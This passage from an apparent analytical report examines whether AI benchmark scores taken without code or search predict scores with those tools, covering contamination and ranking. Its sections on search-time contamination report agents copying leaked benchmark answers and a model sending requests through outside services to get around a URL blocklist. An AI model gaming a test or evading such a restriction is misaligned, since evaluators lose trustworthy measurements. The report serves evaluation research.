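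This reply is sound for ranking, so the lack of practice cannot by itself discredit a closed-book score. But it relies on a correlation across models, whose size has to be measured on models. The 0.40 for job knowledge and the 8% for mortality describe people and cannot replace that measurement. The correlation may also be less stable in models than in people. A developer can weaken the connection between recall and skill in a single release, while the connection between study, practice and judgement in doctors changes slowly, if at all.

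A correlation between test scores and work performance across models also doesn't show how well any one model will do the work. When a person scores 298 on the bar examination, an employer knows roughly what to expect, because thousands of earlier candidates with similar scores went on to practise law. There was no such record for GPT-4. Even if its score ranked it correctly among the models of 2023, a law firm might still have had no idea how many of the contracts it drafted would need rewriting.

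## Experiments with and without code execution

Unlike the physicians in the ABIM trial, a model can take a test both with and without a tool, because nothing carries over between runs unless its software saves it. A tester can therefore measure the tool gain directly. Code execution is a convenient tool to study first because a program usually gives the same answer each time, while search results change.

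### One multiplication, two ways

Multiplying 7,486 by 3,957 gives 29,622,102. A language model writes from left to right, one token at a time, so if it answers immediately, it must write the leading 2 before it has worked out any of the carries that determine it. The thousands digit depends on the sum of four products (6 × 3, 8 × 9, 4 × 5 and 7 × 7), which is 159, plus a carry of 13 from the columns to the right.

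Transformers, the networks behind language models, learn such links between distant digits badly. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a model that had learned them through a special form of training, and concluded that standard training does not push a network towards them. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the layout of the digits, and reports that with a better layout 321 parameters are enough to multiply numbers of any length. Today's chatbots, however, read and write digits in a line.

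Reasoning models avoid much of this problem by writing out their working. To multiply 7,486 by 3,957, they multiply 7,486 by 7, 50, 900 and 3,000, then add the results: 52,402, 374,300, 6,737,400 and 22,458,000. Each step is easy, but a model that writes 6,727,400 for the third product will get 29,612,102, which looks just as plausible as the right answer. If each token is correct with probability *p* and no errors are corrected, a calculation of *T* tokens is correct with probability *p*^*T*. When *p* is 0.9999, that is 99% for 100 tokens and 37% for 10,000. Models do correct some of their errors, so the formula underestimates their accuracy, but long calculations are still more likely to go wrong than short ones.

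With a code tool, the model writes `print(7486 * 3957)`. The harness detects this program, runs it and adds the output, 29622102, to the model's context, the text the model reads before writing more. The model then copies the number into its answer. It no longer has to calculate the product itself, but it can still mistype a digit or multiply where it should have divided.

*Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) described more than 340 experiments from 2023 in which models saw only a few examples of tool use in their prompts and generally did no better than without tools. Developers have since trained models to use tools, so this result is out of date.

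### Contest mathematics

The best-known comparisons use AIME, a school math competition that forbids calculators. OpenAI (2025) reported that its model o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 problems with Python. *AgentMath* (2025) lists the same model at 92.7% without tools. OpenAI warned against comparing the higher score with those of models that had no tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier.

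Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a report commissioned by the model's developer, xAI, recommends disregarding the Python results. Its example is the last problem on a 2025 exam, which asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes whose sum is a multiple of 2,187. No model had solved it unaided at the time. A script can try all 387 million triples, or compute each cube's remainder and count the combinations that fit, but solving it by hand requires an argument about the remainders cubes leave when divided by powers of three.

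Both warnings are right for a reader who wants to compare mathematical skill. But an engineer who needs such a count at work has a computer, so they will care more about the score with Python.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a fuller comparison for two models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. It reports their AIME 2025 accuracy at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how long a model reasons before it answers.

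| Model and effort | No tools | With tools | Tool gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 50.4% | 72.9% | 22.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 80.0% | 91.6% | 11.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 92.5% | 97.9% | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 37.1% | 57.5% | 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 72.1% | 90.4% | 18.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 91.7% | 98.7% | 7.0 |

The six settings rank in almost the same order with and without code execution. Only the two high-effort settings swap places, which makes the rank correlation 0.94, and they differ by less than one problem out of 30 in both cases. These are settings of only two closely related models, so the result is weak evidence about models in general.

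The no-tools score was a worse guide to the level of the score with tools and to how much that score rose with effort. Going from low to high effort raised the larger model's score by 42 points without tools and by 25 with them. Longer thinking evidently replaces some of what Python would otherwise do, so someone who tracked only the no-tools score would have overestimated how much the extra thinking helped a user with Python.

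Another reason for the small gains at high effort is that scores are already close to the maximum. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), an archived leaderboard, shows a top score of 98.13%, so a tool could add at most 1.87 points. Vals AI says it no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

### Ciphers and chemistry

Code execution brings far larger gains when the numbers in a problem were not chosen to be easy for a human to work with. *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested three models on 15 challenges from security contests, in which the solver must break a flawed cipher to recover a hidden string. Each model had three attempts at each challenge in each condition. When the models could only read the files and reason, 7 of 135 attempts succeeded. With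 Python and its standard library, 58 of 135 succeeded, an increase of 37.78 percentage points.

Most of the increase came from RSA, a cipher built on arithmetic with very large numbers. A model may identify the right attack on a badly chosen RSA key but be unable to do the calculations without running code. On classical ciphers, where spotting a pattern matters more, models had one fewer success in 18 attempts with Python than without it. Five of the 15 challenges were not solved by any model, even with tools.

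Iordache deliberately picked tasks where tools should help and stopped each attempt after five minutes, so the 37.78-point difference can't be generalized to cryptography as a whole. The thesis is more useful as a warning about ranking models. Without tools, Claude 4.5 Haiku came first with three successes in 45 attempts, against two for each version of Grok 4.1. When the models could install any software, Haiku came last at 24%, while the reasoning version of Grok reached 53%. The scores without tools were so close to zero that the ranking was due to luck. A firm that needed a model to break half of these ciphers would also have rejected the reasoning version of Grok based on its 4% score without tools.

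In chemistry, the same set of tools helped with one kind of task and hurt with another. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built an agent with 29 tools, including Python, web search and software that predicts reactions, and ran it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tools greatly improved results on specialised tasks. GPT-4o predicted the product of a reaction correctly 12% of the time without the tools and 78% with them. On one task that involved converting chemical names, its score rose from 0% to 70%.

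On exam questions, the agent mostly did worse than the same model without tools. GPT-4o fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on the chemistry questions in MMLU and from 40.5% to 33.8% on those in GPQA. Claude's scores also fell on both, though it gained five points on a set of college-level calculations. A chemist who reviewed GPT-4o's mistakes attributed over 90% of those on MMLU to faulty reasoning, and nearly all of those on the specialised tasks to the tools. Both models are now old, and the drops may have shrunk. Still, a buyer in 2024 who used GPT-4o's 80.5% to predict its performance in a laboratory would have been misled, because it could hardly do the specialised tasks alone but could do many of them with the right software.

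How much a tool improves a model's score depends heavily on how the questions are chosen. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a procedure for building a benchmark that requires FEniCSx, a program for simulating physical systems. The procedure removes every question that a model can answer unaided. GPT-5.5, at its default reasoning level and without tools, solved 121 of the 256 candidates left after earlier screening, so these were removed too. An agent with the software then solved 130 of the remaining 135. By construction, GPT-5.5 fails those 130 questions without the tool and succeeds with it, although it had solved 47% of the 256 candidates unaided. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise kept only the 500 grade-school maths problems that were hardest for a small model, which cut that model's unaided accuracy from 81% to 55%. Selecting questions this way is sensible for testing tool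 use, but the resulting gain is weak evidence of how often a user will need the tool.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), set off a public argument about testing without tools. It gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size could be adjusted. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat without leaving any actor with a rival's agent. The models had to write out every move and could not run code.

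Accuracy held up on small puzzles, declined as they grew, and then fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing it mostly came at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse the models began using fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving the models the algorithm for two of the puzzles, so that they only had to follow it, made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of basic limits on the models' reasoning.

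Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. Lawsen's first objection was that the required answers were too long. A full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or well over 300,000 tokens, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But by Lawsen's own figures, a 64,000-token answer has room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models had failed before nine. Lawsen then suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that abbreviates leaves a correct list unfinished, so an illegal move that early looks like a real error. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example in which a small model made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then put the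 fifth disk on top of the third.

Lawsen's second objection was correct. The models had received zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this and states that *N* pairs can cross in a boat for *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. The boat held three, so six or more pairs could not cross. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and pointed out that the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

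Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen said this was based on only a few trials. The Apple group answered that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one proves little. They compared the models to a student who objects to integrating by hand because software can do it, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands.

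A later experiment, in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), avoids the problem of memorised programs by using randomly generated logical formulas, each a long chain of terms. The model is given the first terms of the chain and 32 rows of data, and must identify the next term. It has to work out what the earlier terms contribute to each row and cancel their effect, so longer chains require more calculation. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts for two frontier models.

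| Earlier terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

The collapse that the Apple group reported appeared again a year later in much stronger models, and impossible puzzles or short answers do not explain it. It also does not predict what those models can do when they can use a computer.

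Shojaee and colleagues asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it could not reliably carry out the steps itself. Inferring one from the other is an extrapolation in Kane's sense, and it fails on this task. Opus 4.8 could not do the longest calculations at all, yet it wrote programs that did them almost every time. It lacked a way to execute the steps. Koplow and colleagues checked this on two smaller models by leaving a successful program in the context, supplying new data and switching execution off. Accuracy dropped to 0.4% or less, and three chances to revise the answer did not help.

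The formulas in these experiments are as artificial as the Tower of Hanoi, and a short program can solve every one of them, which isn't true of many jobs. Testing without tools also makes sense when the aim is to learn how a model reasons unaided. But Lawsen was right that, in practice, a model's failure to write out a long procedure is weak evidence that it doesn't understand the procedure.

### How tools can make results worse

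A model with a calculator has more to do than one without. It must decide when to call the tool, phrase the call correctly and make sense of what comes back. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call the resulting loss the tool-use tax, and they tried to split it into parts by adding one element at a time. Their questions included grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, most of them padded with related but irrelevant text. For GPT-4.1-mini the accuracies were:

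- 90.7% when it reasoned in the ordinary way, without tools;
- 86.8% when the prompt imposed the format of tool calls but offered no tool;
- 48.8% when it could call a calculator that returned nothing useful;
- 76.6% when the calculator worked.

The prompt format therefore lowered the score by 4.0 points and the calling procedure lowered it by another 37.9, while real execution raised it by 27.8, for a net loss of 14.1 points. Two smaller open models lost 16 and 33 points in the same way. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, all three models had a net loss of less than three points.

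The net figures are more convincing than the split, because a calculator that returns nothing useful may confuse a model in ways that a working one would not. That would exaggerate both the harm from the procedure and the benefit of execution. The irrelevant text does not seem to explain the loss, because GPT-4.1-mini lost even more, 17.8 points, on the original problems without that text. The most likely explanation is that these sums are easy enough to do without help, so the calculator added little and created many chances for error. In one variant the tool returned the correct final answer and the model still got only 82% right, which suggests that the model or the harness handled tools badly. Stronger models may well lose much less.

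Tools do not always improve a model's score. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on questions about industrial machines and found an overall score of 13.3% without tools and 10.4% with them, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Of the model's 471 tool calls, 370 went to a forecasting tool that lowered its accuracy, and one went to the manuals that contained the evidence for some of the answers. In *ReVision* (2026), tools raised a large open model's accuracy on all six sets of questions about images, but the model got some questions wrong with tools that it had answered correctly without them.

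Tools may also change how a model reaches a correct answer. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, from a set of 1,679 for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini's from 45.1% to 64.4%. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of correct solutions from the same model, one written with Python and one without, it more often preferred the reasoning in the one without. Typically, a model using Python would search numerically for the minimum of an expression and report the smallest value it found, without showing that nothing smaller exists.

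The ACL 2026 conference accepted the paper. Megagon Labs, where the three researchers work, reports the 19.3 points in its summary alongside the finding that models without tools won up to 41.5% more of the comparisons. The two numbers come from different models. The 41.5% comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which won 58.6% of comparisons without Python and 41.4% with it, and was slightly less accurate with Python. The judge was almost evenly split on o4-mini and clearly preferred the solutions Claude Opus 4 wrote with Python. Both of these models did worse with Python on other measures, such as the share of steps in the reference solution that they left out, but that measure also penalises valid solutions that take another route.

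The evidence that models reason worse with Python is real but uneven, and much of it depends on one model's grading of others. Worse reasoning matters most to clients who need the argument as well as the answer, such as teachers and auditors. For them, a high score with Python could overstate how useful the work will be, because the test checks only the final answer.

### When a score without a calculator is informative

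A model's score without tools is a good guide to its score with them when the questions are hard for reasons other than calculation. On GPQA Diamond, tools never added more than one point to gpt-oss-120b's score at any level of effort. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) similarly found that agents that work with images often did about as well with their tools disabled, and occasionally better. Someone choosing a model to explain reaction mechanisms can therefore use a closed-book chemistry score without worrying much about the missing calculator.

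On tests that need a moderate amount of calculation, such as AIME, scores without tools can still rank models roughly correctly, but they understate how well the models do with Python. The understatement is largest for models whose reasoning is short, so it will distort a comparison between a fast, cheap model and a slow one.

For long exact calculations, a model's score without code execution is almost useless for predicting its performance with code. Models that can break ciphers or run simulations well with code can all score near zero without it, so their scores show neither how capable each model is with code nor how the models rank. The score without code also can't be relied on to track progress, since it can stay flat while performance with code improves.

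A tester who is unsure which case applies can make the numbers longer in a sample of questions without changing the solution method. If the model's score without tools falls sharply, much of that score reflects its accuracy at long arithmetic, which a user with Python doesn't need from the model.

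## Experiments with and without web search

A Python interpreter runs a program exactly as written, but a search engine may return the right page, an outdated one or nothing useful. Answering a question by searching therefore takes several abilities. One question in Google's FACTS benchmarks asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan status, a designation for rare-disease drugs, to the drug numbered DB11978 in a public database. A model that has memorised the answer, October, can give it without searching. Any other model has to recognise that it lacks the answer, find out which drug has that number, look for the agency's decision, and avoid mistaking a page about a similar drug for the right one.

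A closed-book test measures how much a model can recall. If the scoring separates "I don't know" from a wrong answer, the test can also measure whether the model detects gaps in its recall. It doesn't measure how well the model searches or judges sources. A model that recalls more may be better at both, as the stronger physicians in the ABIM trial seemed to be, but only a test with search can confirm that.

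### Recall and search in the FACTS benchmarks

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on 2,104 short factual questions without search, and on 1,884 other questions, most of which need several steps, with search. All the models used the same search engine. The table shows results for seven of them, including the share of questions each declined to answer.

| Model | Correct, no search | Declined, no search | Correct, with search | Declined, with search |
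|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 3.8% | 64.6% | 3.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 10.5% | 66.2% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47 points higher than GPT-5 mini on recall but four points lower on search. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.23.

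How the researchers chose questions probably explains part of this. They dropped every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, and for some groups of questions they also dropped those that a Gemini model could answer with search. This filtering puts the models used for it at a disadvantage, and probably closely related models too. Without the two Gemini 2.5 models, the correlation is 0.47, which is still too low for a buyer to rely on. The two tests also use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure how much it gains from tools.

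The share of questions that a model declines to answer is more consistent between tests with and without search than its accuracy is. Without search, GPT-5 mini scored slightly lower than o4-mini on recall, but it gave wrong answers to about 16% of the questions, against about 69% for o4-mini. With search, the two models were almost equally accurate, but o4-mini gave wrong answers about 27% of the time and GPT-5 mini about 10%. Across all 15 models, the rankings by how often they declined were similar with and without search, with a correlation of 0.79. A closed-book test that counts refusals separately can therefore help predict how readily a model will guess when it has a search engine, even if the test's accuracy score predicts little.

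### The same questions with search on and off

In August 2026, Kale's *Look It Up* gave four models the same 783 factual questions with and without search. All the answers dated from before the models' training data ended. Kale then rewrote some questions to ask about the present, such as who runs a company now, and kept 288 whose answers had changed since training. The models chose whether to search and could do so at most twice per question.

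| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Changed facts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |

On the older facts, the four models ranked in the same order with and without search, but their closed-book scores were 14 to 33 points lower. The weaker models gained the most, as the weaker students at Imperial College seem to have done when their exam became open-book. A buyer who saw only the closed-book scores would have thought GPT-5-mini was far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the gap with search was about two points.

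On questions about changed facts, the models failed to search 6% to 13% of the time, and they answered all of those questions incorrectly. A closed-book test cannot detect this failure. The models also often answered incorrectly when they did search. Two annotators examined a sample of these errors and attributed most to badly worded queries or weak and outdated sources. They attributed only 7% to 16%, depending on the model, to mishandling good evidence.

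Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the older questions. Searching corrected 295 of its answers, made 33 right answers wrong and left 143 wrong. Kale gives similar counts for the other models, but those for the two larger ones are inconsistent. They include 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong without search, but its score of 75.5% means it got only about 192 wrong.

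Kale also asked the models how confident they were. Without search, their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 8 to 14 points on average, and with search by 17 to 27 points. Kale attributes the change to overconfidence, but that can't fully explain it. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time, so it could overstate its accuracy by at most 9.3 points on average, yet its gap was 17. Still, a client should be wary of assuming that a model's confidence means the same thing once it can search.

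Scores also depend heavily on the search engine and how the model uses it. Kale ran a Google search for every changed-fact question and gave the model a summary of the top two results. All four models then scored between 85% and 91%, up from between 61% and 71% with their built-in search. A test that allows search therefore measures a model with one particular search system, and its score may not hold for a company that connects the same model to a different one.

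How much search helps depends on the benchmark. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three agents from Perplexity with and without search. With search, the score of the most thorough agent, Sonar Deep Research, more than doubled on SimpleQA and roughly tripled on HLE. On GPQA, search changed no agent's score by more than the margin of error, although the researchers ran all 448 questions four times.

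Han and colleagues conclude that models can solve most GPQA questions from what they already know. But search also didn't help the agents with the questions they got wrong, so the questions seem to be "Google-proof" for models as well as people, or at least for Perplexity's 2025 agents. For this kind of question, a closed-book score predicts the score with search well.

*BrowseMaster* (2025) reports the other extreme on BrowseComp, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero without web access. OpenAI's research agent scored between about 10% and 51.5% at its launch, depending on how much computing it could use, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team of agents, and GPT-5.5 had reached 84.4%, according to R&D World (2026). As with the ciphers, scores so close to zero without the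 tool don't predict performance with it.

Questions about academic literature come close to this extreme. In *ScholarSearch* (2025), GPT-4o answered 3.6% of questions correctly without search, and a version of it built for search answered 18.8%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini went from 2.2% to 10.3%. GPT-4o scored higher both with and without search, but its 1.4-point lead without search is weak evidence for the 8.5-point lead it had with search.

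### When the search finds the test

The main argument for banning search is that a model may find the test's answers online instead of working them out. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, restricts access to HLE and GPQA, but other users had uploaded public copies that included the answers. In some logs, the agent identified the dataset it had found, stopped its own calculation and gave the listed answer.

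The researchers measured how often this happened by recording every page the agents retrieved. They flagged a question if the address of one of its pages contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. About 3.4% of questions were flagged on HLE, 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest. Flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

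Losing 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall HLE score by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that even small effects matter on a benchmark where o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points. Half a point would not have reversed that lead, but it could reverse a smaller one.

However, the half-point figure covers only one website. In another condition, the researchers restricted search to pages dated before each benchmark's release, which should exclude every copy of it. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, but stayed well above the scores without search. The drop may overstate contamination because the restriction also removes useful newer pages, or understate it because Perplexity's filter relies on date information that some pages lack. In any case, a good part of the gain from search came from pages that were online before the benchmark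 existed.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch as it answered six sets of medical questions. They had a language model read each page the agent opened, rather than check only its web address, and record whether the page gave away the answer. MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions that many study websites have copied, was the worst affected. The agent found leaked answers to 507 of its 2,089 questions, or 24%. The agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time just after.

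Even so, most of the agent's gain from search on MedMCQA seems to have been legitimate. The agent scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. With search, it scored about 85% on the questions with no detected leak, so leaks account for two or three points of the nearly 15-point gain. This assumes that the leaked questions were about as hard as the others and that the detector caught most of the leaks.

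Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on the questions for which no benchmark-related address turned up. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions. Counting all three as wrong would lower the score by two points, so the rest of the gap may reflect differences between the questions.

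A high rate of leaks doesn't necessarily inflate a score, either. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another set based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so those pages could have added little to its score.

It is sometimes hard to say what counts as a leak. An agent from the company Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA. On PubMedQA, Wang and colleagues counted leaks on 78% of the questions, which come from PubMed articles. Retrieving the source article would be cheating on a test of medical reasoning, but it would be a success on a test of medical research, because a doctor who wanted to know what a trial had found would want an assistant to retrieve the article reporting it.

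### What blocklists and transcript reviews miss

Developers who allow search usually try to stop models from finding the answers online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 prints the company's full blocklist for HLE, which has more than 70 entries, including Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, homework sites, web archives, a translation service and individual posts on X. Neither the search tool nor the tool for opening pages could access these sources. Claude Opus 5 then read every transcript and flagged answers that seemed to come from pages about HLE, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

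A model can get around a list of blocked URLs by reaching the same material another way. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model allowed to open any URL it wrote could run its own code on outside web services and send arbitrary requests from there. The company now lets the model open only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in search results or links on earlier pages.

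A blocklist also blocks only the sites that someone thought to include. Benchmark makers often put a canary string, a unique piece of text, into a dataset so that developers can recognise copies and exclude them from training, but Han and colleagues found that people had removed the strings from some copies. Shopping sites that turn search queries into permanent public pages are a less obvious source of leaks. According to *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agents that query such sites during a test can leave traces of their work for later agents to find. One AliExpress address on Anthropic's blocklist may be there for this reason.

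Checking addresses alone can also raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues found that when the search results included addresses related to a benchmark, the agent did better than usual on four of the six question sets and worse on the other two. Many of those pages did not contain the answer, or the agent never opened them.

Reading the transcripts is more accurate, but it also misses cases. On one set of questions, Wang and colleagues' detector caught 83% of the leaks that human annotators had found. After improving its detection software, Anthropic found three more contaminated answers in its best single-agent BrowseComp run for Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Outside testers often can't read the transcripts, because many commercial agents show only their final report and a list of sources.

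These precautions can also make a model look worse than it is. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran as a team of agents, the improved software flagged 11 BrowseComp answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong, as the company later did with confirmed cases on HLE, would have denied the agents credit for eight questions they could answer without the leaks. Blocking web archives and translation services can also understate a model's ability, since people doing real research use both.

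### Comparing the two errors

When a test is meant to predict how accurately a model will answer factual questions with search, banning search usually causes a larger error than leaks do. The ban understated accuracy by 14 to 33 points in Kale's tests and by about 15 points on MedMCQA. Measured leaks raised accuracy by between half a point and about three points. Undetected leaks would narrow the difference, but they would have to be several times as common as the detected ones to close it.

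Contamination is a greater problem for ranking leading models that are only a point or two apart, or for tracking progress on a public benchmark over years. Copies of a benchmark accumulate and agents get better at finding them, so scores can rise even if the models have not improved at anything else. An old benchmark with open search and no checks is therefore a poor way to measure progress over time.

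If a model will have web search in real use, it is usually better to allow search in the test and control what the model can find.

### Ways to allow search without the answers

One method is to give every model the same fixed collection of pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one with 100,195 documents for 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and had it look for pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and filling gaps. To make searching difficult, the researchers added pages that turned up in searches for parts of each question but did not help answer it.

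Because the pages never change, a tester can repeat the test exactly or change only the search software. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a traditional search method that matches words and 70.1% with a newer one that compares meanings. The same change raised GPT-4.1's score from 14.6% to 35.4%.

A frozen collection is easier to search than the web, though, because it is small and contains all the evidence for every question. Chen and colleagues also had to drop questions for which o3 and the students couldn't assemble that evidence, and these may have been among the hardest. *CORE* (2026) describes a version that uses a general collection of 553 million web documents, assembled independently of the benchmark. This version is much more like the real web but has only 57 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points.

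Another method is to keep the questions private. Cheng and colleagues publish only about half of the FACTS questions, and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, runs the tests itself. This protects a closed-book test well. With search, however, each run makes the questions less private, because the agent sends pieces of them to an outside search engine, and some may end up on public pages like those of the shopping sites.

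Testers can also keep writing new questions. Anthropic uses a benchmark from the group MathArena that draws problems each month from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. These problems are only safe from contamination if the abstracts are newer than the model's training data. Mythos 5.1's training data run to June 2026, and Anthropic could not rule out that they included some of the abstracts used for the June problems. An agent with open search could also look for the abstract, which usually states the result.

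Using new questions with an older, frozen collection of web pages solves most of these problems. Because the pages were saved before the questions were written, none of them can be a copy of the test. The tester still has to use the questions before developers train on them. The collection also goes out of date, so it cannot test whether a model notices that a fact has changed since its training. Kale's models sometimes failed to notice this even with a live search engine.

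## Comparisons across models: do restricted scores rank models as open-tool scores do?

Kale's four models ranked in the same order with and without search, but across the 15 models in the FACTS benchmarks, the rank correlation between recall and search scores was only 0.23. Neither result is conclusive. A leaderboard that tests many models on many benchmarks gives more reliable evidence.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis is a company that runs every model itself with a single harness. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks. Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic because they imitate paid work or require tools over many steps: GDPval; Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent completes tasks through a computer's command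 line; and two τ-Bench tests, in which an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer. Most of the other eight, including GPQA Diamond and HLE, require a single answer.

Every pair of benchmarks had a positive rank correlation, and the average was 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. If scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that when two models are picked at random, the one that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about 80% of the time. The correlation is much higher than those for the human selection tests, and it supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that abilities correlate across models. How much a buyer can rely on it depends on what causes it.

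### One main factor

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. In the simplest version, each model has one hidden ability, *f*. Its standardised score on benchmark *j* is *λⱼf* + *εⱼ*, where *λⱼ* is the benchmark's loading and *εⱼ* covers luck and anything that only this benchmark measures. If the *ε* terms are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81.

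To decide how many factors the data support, Zhu compared the data with a same-sized table of random numbers. The first factor accounted for as much variance as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, far more than chance would produce. The second accounted for only as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, less than the 1.57 that random data can easily reach, so by this rule there is only one factor.

A model's release date explains about half of the variance in that factor, so the factor may not simply be intelligence. If newer models are better at everything, scores on a physics exam and a customer-service test will correlate across models even if the two skills are unrelated, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages.

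Zhu therefore fitted a trend line to each benchmark's scores by release date, kept only each model's distance above or below the line, and repeated the analysis. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error on that change runs from a rise of five points to a fall of 33. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because their developers learned how to build better ones. But a buyer usually chooses among models released at about the same time, so the part of the correlation that comes from release dates doesn't help with that choice.

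The table shows some of the loadings after the adjustment for date. The column names follow Zhu's descriptions of the three factors.

| Benchmark | Agentic work | Academic knowledge | Physics and hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
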